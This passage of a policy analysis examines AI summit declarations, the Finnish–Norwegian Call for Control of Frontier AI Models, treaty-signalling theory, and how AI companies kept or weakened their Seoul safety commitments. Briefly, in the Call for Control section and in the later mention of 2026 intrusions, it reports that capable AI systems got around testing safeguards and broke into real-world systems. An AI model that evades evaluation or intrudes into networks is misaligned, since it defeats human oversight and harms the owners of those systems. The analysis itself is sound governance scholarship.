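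Britain's stated reason for refusing, that the statement was not serious enough, is harder to assess because it makes the government look good. A government that simply wanted to stay close to Washington would also have preferred to give that reason. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, take the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley, and point to its continued spending on AI safety work.

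If Britain refused the Paris text because it was too weak on security, it should have refused a weaker one and signed a stronger one. Its later choices are a rough test of that reason, and neither fits. In New Delhi a year later, it endorsed a declaration that never uses the words "risk" or "safety", according to a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis. When Finland and Norway launched a much more specific text in September 2026, Britain was not among the first signers. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since ministers change and Britain may have had other objections to the later text.

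### The American signature in New Delhi

On the last scheduled day of the New Delhi summit, US delegation head Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then signed the summit declaration, which India published the next day. India had delayed the text by a day to collect as many signatures as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today.

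The American position was the same this time, but the text had changed. CEPA notes that the New Delhi declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. An administration opposed to regulation could therefore sign it without giving anything up. The declaration still mentions AI's growing demands on natural resources, which Washington had reportedly disliked in the Paris text, but those passages may have mattered less than the ones on governance.

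The speech also shows how little the signature bound the United States. If other governments had expected the declaration to constrain it, Kratsios's remark would have looked like a repudiation. Instead, the United States signed a bilateral declaration with India that same day, promising a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, concluded from the United States' decision to sign the declaration that the AI industry approved of its agenda. When everyone already knows a signer's position, its signature can reveal much more about the text than about the signer.

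### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, during the week when world leaders gather at the UN in New York, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signers are the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The signers wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

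The signers asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

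The Call is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it specifies no thresholds. The signers want testing to be mandatory but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. Still, the Call asks for more than any of the summit declarations, and its signers differ accordingly. Of the eight countries that had signed all five summit texts, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore were among the first signers of the Call. France, Italy, Japan and South Korea were not.

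The governments with the most prominent AI developers on their territory were all missing at the launch:

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed |
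| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, at launch, 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Most signatories therefore gave up little by signing the Call. Some, such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have AI developers of their own, but the companies that would bear most of the cost of mandatory testing are American and Chinese. A government with no frontier developer can support strict tests whether or not it would accept them for its own companies. A government trying to catch up may even hope that the tests will slow the leaders. The signatures show that these governments want oversight, but they are weak evidence of how the signatories would behave if they were ahead.

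The American absence adds little to what observers already knew, because an administration that rejects global governance was unlikely to sign a request for a new international institution. China's absence is more puzzling, since its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Beijing may have disliked the mention of verification, or preferred an institution of its own design. It may also have preferred to deal with Washington directly, as the two governments announced their own AI dialogue days later.

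France was missing from the Call's launch list but clearly wasn't hostile to the initiative. Seven weeks after the Call, Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call, whose text credits the Finnish and Norwegian initiative as part of the groundwork. Governments may hold back from a text because they want to lead one themselves. At Macron's meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed putting AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, while his Japanese counterpart, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

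Nine more countries soon joined the Call, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but the United States and China had still not joined in late October. Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reports, citing the Norwegian government's website, that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do.

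Joining such a scheme would reveal more than signing the Call. A government that reports an incident exposes a failure by one of its own companies or agencies, and a government that is racing would have more failures to hide.

### Why governments choose non-binding texts

None of these texts is a treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Paris Call under "diplomatic statement", and the Élysée published it as a press release. Scholars of international law have found several better explanations than insincerity for why governments avoid treaties.

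Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gives four reasons why governments keep agreements informal. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification at home, be able to change the terms as circumstances change, or reach agreement quickly. One of his examples is the bargain that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have time to negotiate as a treaty. But Lipson also explains that a treaty publicly puts a state's reputation at stake, so a state that chooses a less formal text shows others that it wants to stake less.

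In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe an agreement as harder the more binding and precise it is, and the more power it gives an outside body to interpret and enforce it. Softer agreements are quicker to negotiate and intrude less on sovereignty. They also let governments learn about a problem before settling the rules, and make compromise easier between states that want different things. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences. For the same reason, Abbott and Snidal argue, a willingness to accept hard law helps to identify the states least likely to break their commitments.

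Nearly all of these reasons apply to AI, a fast-moving technology on which the main powers disagree. A government that favors restraint might prefer an informal text so that it can tighten the rules when models improve, while one racing to develop AI might prefer an informal text so that it can ignore the rules. When every government at a summit has a respectable reason for informality, the choice of form reveals almost nothing about any of them. Their choices would reveal more if someone proposed a binding text and some governments rejected it.

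Informal promises can still have a good record of compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading much into such records. They argued that states often comply with treaties because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The three defined the depth of cooperation as the gap between what an agreement requires and what a state would have done without it. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

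By the earlier calculation, the penalty needed to deter cheating grows in proportion to the length of the promised delay. Suppose a racing government gains 2 units for every month of promised delay that it secretly skips, and inspectors detect one breach in five. The penalty must then exceed 10 units for a one-month promise and 60 for a six-month promise. With no penalty, racing governments will keep only promises to do what they would have done anyway.

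The summit record, though short, fits this. The Bletchley signers looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. The scientific report they supported came out on time. The plan for risk thresholds, the one ambition that would have started to define limits on models, lapsed. The summits would score well on a count of kept promises, but mostly for holding more meetings and publishing a report.

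### Whether treaties screen or constrain

If governments adopted a binding treaty on AI, its members would probably behave better than non-members. That alone would not show that the treaty had changed anyone's behaviour, because governments that already behaved well might have been more likely to join.

Political scientists have argued over this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary trade with other countries. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted it were much less likely to impose such restrictions, and took this as evidence that legal commitment constrains them.

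Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that accepted Article VIII already differed from the others, including in ways researchers could not observe directly. She statistically modelled both the decision to accept the obligation and the decision to restrict payments, and found that the commitment itself had little effect once she allowed for the factors that led governments to make it. On her account, the article mostly screens for governments that were going to comply anyway.

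Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered her in the same journal that year. They accepted that selection was a problem but objected to the assumptions in her model. When they compared governments that were alike except for their acceptance of Article VIII, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because governments should hesitate to make a commitment that constrains them if they doubt they can keep it.

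Screening is more useful than constraint to an observer trying to learn a government's type, since a government that complies only out of fear may stop once the penalty weakens. Constraint may matter more for the safety of AI over the next year or two. The summit texts so far seem too weak to do much of either, because they require too little to deter a racing government from signing and carry no penalty for ignoring them.

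The IMF evidence is a limited guide to AI. A payment restriction is public, and the firms it hurts will complain. Outsiders can't as easily see a secret training run or a skipped safety test.

### How officials feel about promises they may break

Even without enforcement, a text might screen out some governments if leaders dislike making promises they expect to break. *No False Promises*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, tested this on 95 senior Americans with an average of 22 years of relevant experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives.

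Each participant read about a proposed trade agreement. Some read a version in which an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules by taking away some of the agreement's benefits, while others read a version with no formal means of punishment. Participants rated how likely they were to sign on a five-step scale, then answered again after learning that their own country had a 50% chance of being unable to comply.

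Their average answer fell by 0.74 of a step, or roughly 15 percentage points in the likelihood of signing. Most put the chance above 60% before the news and below 60% after it. The fall was only 3 points larger when the agreement had formal enforcement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that elites avoid false promises mainly for reasons other than formal enforcement, such as lost reputation or informal retaliation. Participants who cared more about the future were also more reluctant to sign, which fits that explanation.

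This suggests that voluntary texts can carry some information, but a fall of 15 points is modest. Suppose 90% of racing governments would sign an AI text, and reluctance to make a false promise reduced this to 75%. If every restrained government signed, a signature would raise an observer's belief that the government is restrained from 40% to 47%, rather than to 43%.

The experiment may also overstate the effect for AI. The researchers reminded everyone that failing to comply could damage their country's credibility, which officials drafting a summit text may not be thinking about. The participants learned that their country might be unable to comply, which is different from planning not to. Most importantly, the trade agreement contained obligations that a country could fail to meet, while an official has little reason to worry about a 50% chance of failing to "strive" for cooperation. The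 same reluctance would have more effect on a text with precise promises, even a voluntary one.

Governments can sign a binding treaty as insincerely as a communiqué if they expect no consequences. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that Russia has joined eleven of eighteen global human rights treaties and openly violates them, and that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without a politically workable plan for meeting its targets.

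### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments had a binding text on AI available while they were writing the summit statements. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, four days before leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration. It opened for signature in Vilnius that September. The ten signatories on the first day included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025.

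Unlike a summit text, the convention creates legal duties, though it provides for no court or fines. Under the general law of treaties, a government that signs must not act to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A government that ratifies must adopt laws or other measures to carry out the convention, set up effective oversight at home, and report regularly to a conference of the member states. The convention also requires a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and calls for members to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

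However, the exemptions are wide. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each member can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other measures.

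A government in an AI race could therefore ratify the convention and still do most of the work that worries its rivals, such as training larger models and building military systems. The drafters wanted to protect people from the misuse of AI, for example in policing or public services. Ratifying the convention may reveal something about how a government treats its citizens, but much less about whether it will hold back in a race.

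Signing the convention was also easy compared with ratifying it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and by mid-2025 no signatory had ratified it. Ratification would begin to separate committed governments from the rest, because ministers have to take the text to a parliament and say which laws they will change. Slow ratification does not prove insincerity, since many governments take years to ratify treaties they fully support. The United States signed under Biden, but a president would normally need a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify a treaty, so the American signature is weak evidence of what any later administration will do.

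China's absence is again not a refusal, because China did not take part in drafting the convention, and states that did not can join only by invitation once it is in force.

### The case for weak terms

Defenders of voluntary statements do not usually claim that the texts restrain anyone now. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI regulation, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential". To him it mattered most that there were any commitments at all, and he wanted countries to build binding law on them. About 400 scientists were more impatient. In an October 2026 open letter, described in Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they said that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough and called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious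 incidents.

Russell's view has precedents. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a treaty, but it set no targets for cutting the chemicals that deplete it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The other argument is that a weak text with the United States and China is worth more than a strong one without them. Suppose, for illustration, that those two countries account for 90% of the most dangerous AI work. A strict agreement among the rest that cut their share of this work by a fifth would reduce the total by 2%. A weak text that everyone signed would do better only if it reduced the total by more than 2%. Regular meetings might achieve such a small reduction by spreading good testing methods, but the texts themselves give little reason to assume that they do.

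In a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that groups that start with the most willing states and admit others gradually can reach deeper agreements than groups that admit everyone at the start, because the most reluctant members do not set the terms. The Call for Control has grown in roughly this way, but the willing states are not the ones with the leading developers, so its founders have few frontier models to apply their rules to.

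The Élysée text of the Paris Call offers some evidence of whether earlier statements led to stronger ones. It lists the work it builds on, including the commitments that companies made in Seoul, the G7's discussions and the September Call, but not the Paris Statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration, which had the most signatures and the softest terms. The list is only a selection, but it is striking that France left out its own summit's statement. The firmer language may also owe more to the AI systems that broke into real networks in the summer of 2026 than to any earlier declaration.

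Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September Call, saying that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. A government can sign a statement and enforce its laws as well, but its rivals would learn far more from enforcement against its own companies than from the signature.

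## The Seoul company commitments and what breaking them cost

AI companies signed their own text in Seoul, and on paper they promised more than the governments did. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, Zhipu AI in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. By the next summit, in France, each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks from its models it would treat as intolerable and what it would do in response.

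Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so by the earlier calculation this promise needs a much smaller penalty than one a company can break in private. Most of the other Seoul promises are easier to break in private.

### Which promises an outsider can check

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has an opening passage and eight numbered clauses:

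| Clause | What each company promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Yes |
| Opening | Give public reasons for any change of approach | Yes, by comparing versions |
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Partly, if the company publishes results |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close models come to them | The thresholds, yes; the monitoring, rarely |
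| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Yes, though only the plan |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it | The procedure, yes; the decision, mostly not |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Hardly, since the text names no amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | The roles, if published |
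| VII | Be open about how it carries out these promises, unless that would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Partly, since the company judges the exceptions |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Yes, but "they don't" would be a valid answer |

Clause IV is the promise that rivals and regulators would most like to rely on, but the company itself sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. When it releases a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether it found the risk tolerable or ignored its own finding that the risk was too high. If it abandons a model, they may never hear about it, so the company gets little credit for keeping its word. Companies sometimes announce that they are holding back, as OpenAI did with its training pauses in 2026, but clause IV does not require them to.

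An outsider could detect a breach if the company had published a measurable threshold and then published test results above it. The signers accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the commitments don't specify who should be able to do this.

Companies can also change course in two ways without clearly breaking the commitments. Their approaches to the eight clauses "may evolve" as the science develops, if they publicly explain why. A company could therefore drop its promise to stop, give its reasons and argue that it had kept to the text. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that has fallen behind can argue that it has nothing to report.

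### Who met the deadline

The deadline required little that was new from three of the 16 companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates OpenAI's framework to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024, the month of the summit.

The other 13 companies had almost nine months to publish frameworks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver did so, several of them in the last few days. xAI published a document that METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, recorded as a draft in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi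 published nothing.

Four more companies signed after the summit. The American companies Magic and Nvidia now have frameworks, while the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax had none when METR updated its list in late 2025. By then, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework, two had published something narrower and six had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

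The deadline probably had some effect, since the number of original signers with a finished framework rose from three to nine in nine months. The governments' plan for risk thresholds, due on the same date, produced no visible result. But companies also faced other growing pressures, including European rules that would soon require such documents.

Companies that missed the deadline suffered no visible penalty. The Paris summit took place in Mistral's home country, and the governments did not mention in their statement there which companies had kept the promise. Some of the six may have thought the promise no longer applied to them. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

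### How good the frameworks are

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document, so several groups have graded what the companies wrote. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, rated the signers in its Seoul Commitment Tracker days after the deadline. It found that most had not kept every part of the promise, and named Meta, Mistral and xAI among them, although Meta had published a framework. In the same announcement, Jimmy Pham warned that companies could profit from the reputation that safety promises bring without following through, which is another example of the pooling problem.

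Some published frameworks leave out all or part of the promise to halt development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all 12 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. All six companies had signed up to clause IV, which covers both.

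Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents in the most detail, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

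Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. It is fairer to compare companies with the best that any AI company has already promised. A framework that combined the highest-scoring passage on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more than they do by adopting commitments that others have already made.

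However, 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold gives up little by promising strict measures, just as governments without frontier developers gave up little by signing the Call for Control. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote, while the Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so the grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several of the experts have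 long warned about advanced AI.

The table shows the Seoul signers that appear in the index:

| Company | SaferAI score for its framework, 2025 | Institute's grade for safety frameworks, 2026 | Institute's overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D− | D− |
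| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The two sets of graders agree on the leaders. But Z.ai, which broke its promise to publish a framework, has a better overall grade than xAI, which eventually published one. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation. Whether or not that is right, publishing a framework is weak evidence of how carefully a company behaves. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection to the grading does not explain why Mistral has published no framework.

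Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides an indirect check on Clause VII, which covers openness, by scoring how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria and the addition of new companies. IBM, which never published a framework on severe risks, scored highest with 95, and xAI tied for last with 14.

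Results were similarly uneven for the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Academics later scored the companies on public evidence of what they had done, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, so outsiders could not tell whether they had broken their promise or kept it without saying so.

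### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and the documentation would follow. After complaints from researchers and journalists, it published a six-page card in mid-April and a fuller one by the end of the month.

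In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Both sides could defend their position because the Seoul signers promised to "publicly report" what their models can and can't do but set no deadline. The parliamentarians wanted Google to set a timetable for these reports. OpenAI also relied on loose wording, in this case the word "frontier", when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, saying the model was not a frontier model.

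Google's next framework, version 3.0, was less specific in several places, according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 2.0 had defined one danger level for automated AI research as doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 instead refers to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates, which an outsider would struggle to measure. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". However, Google added sections on manipulation and on models that pursue goals of their own.

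xAI missed a deadline of its own. Its February 2025 draft applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It published that version in August. In July, between the missed date and the new framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

The xAI case is one of the few in which outsiders could compare a model with a published threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and that the final framework no longer contained them. xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the draft, it promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but in the final version it wrote "we may notify". The old thresholds may have been badly chosen,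 but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. Under the Seoul text, failing to explain them is itself a breach.

xAI's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from D to F between the winter of 2025 and July 2026, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. It also stopped answering the institute's survey, which it had done for every earlier edition.

### Promises that depend on rivals

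In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

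Other companies have written similar conditions. Google's version 3.0 lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' released models already pose. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply to a model whose dangerous abilities a rival already offers.

There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. An unconditional promise to stop while a rival races ahead is hard to believe because the company would have a strong reason to break it. A conditional promise commits the company to less, so it may be more honest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

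Risk can build up when companies use each other as the standard. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, because they consider that increase marginal. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had been met.

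### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean it would pause alone if it had to. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without that commitment.

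Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the old pledge always had a way out. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. A footnote in a later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

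Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the pledge discouraged honest testing, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to a costly pause. The second argument applies to every company that signed clause IV, because each one judges its own models.

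The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others do. Its strictest security standard, meant to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also added a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", and promised to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

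Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still regretted the loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

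The removal is easy to believe, like the American refusal in Paris, because it made Anthropic look less cautious. But it makes the company's remaining promises harder to trust. Some people complained that Anthropic had let its pledge seem more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund accept that this could reasonably lower confidence in its new commitments.

The policy has also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic revised it four times between September 2023 and February 2026, counting the change to version 3.0. METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 by November 2026, so there had been four more revisions in nine months.

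### What the companies lost

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Yet Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition and still ranked first. It also received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−.

This may be why customers had so little power to punish it. A company that left Anthropic over the missing pledge would have had to move to a developer with a lower safety grade. There is no public sign that any signer lost a significant number of customers over its Seoul promises, though quiet departures would be hard to detect.

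Investors had a reason to welcome the change, because a company's promise to stop work on its most valuable product is a risk to its owners. Anthropic sold shares to the public later in 2026 (Zvi, *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI). Given the listing, dropping the pledge probably didn't cost Anthropic much investment. But the listing doesn't prove that investors were indifferent to the pledge, since demand for Anthropic's models had grown enormously in the meantime.

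Staff might have been more likely to object, since many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution. Researchers have left the company, but people leave AI companies for many reasons, and only something like exit interviews would show how many left over the pledge.

Anthropic seems to have lost more by keeping a promise than by dropping one. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's models earlier in 2026, and that Anthropic lost the contract after refusing because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company racing to develop AI would have found that loss hard to accept, but the refusal was evidence about military uses rather than about how fast Anthropic would develop its models. Some of the institute's reviewers still criticised the company's other military work.

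### How a voluntary promise can acquire a legal penalty

In the United States, the oldest route is consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement that would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. Companies write their own privacy policies, and the FTC has treated breaking them as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty after finding that Facebook had violated the order.

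The same law would apply more easily to some Seoul promises than to others. A false claim that outside experts had tested a model before release would be easier to pursue, because it concerns a fact. A broken promise to stop development would be harder, since the FTC would have to show that customers had relied on it. Wording such as "may consider" is harder still to prove false. A company that announces a change of policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did, is probably safe. As in the Facebook case, the large penalty may come only after a second violation.

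California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, more directly requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which turns one of the Seoul promises into a legal duty. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

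In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company had classed as high-risk for hacking, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

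A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much every 26 minutes. If the authorities detected one breach in five, the expected fine would be $200,000 per breach, far less than the developer would lose by delaying a release. Publicity from a court case, or several violations at once, could make a breach cost considerably more.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois' SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as legislation in force or due to take effect.

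The European Union's rules carry the largest penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation in California.

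A developer can show that it complies with EU law by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral signed the Code, so European law may force it to produce the framework that it did not produce by the Seoul deadline, though the public may still not see the full version. Meta refused to sign and has to show compliance in another way.

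Legal penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators enforce mainly the narrower document, Anthropic can keep its more ambitious promises voluntary and revise them at will. But California bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could bring some of those voluntary promises under the law.

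### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

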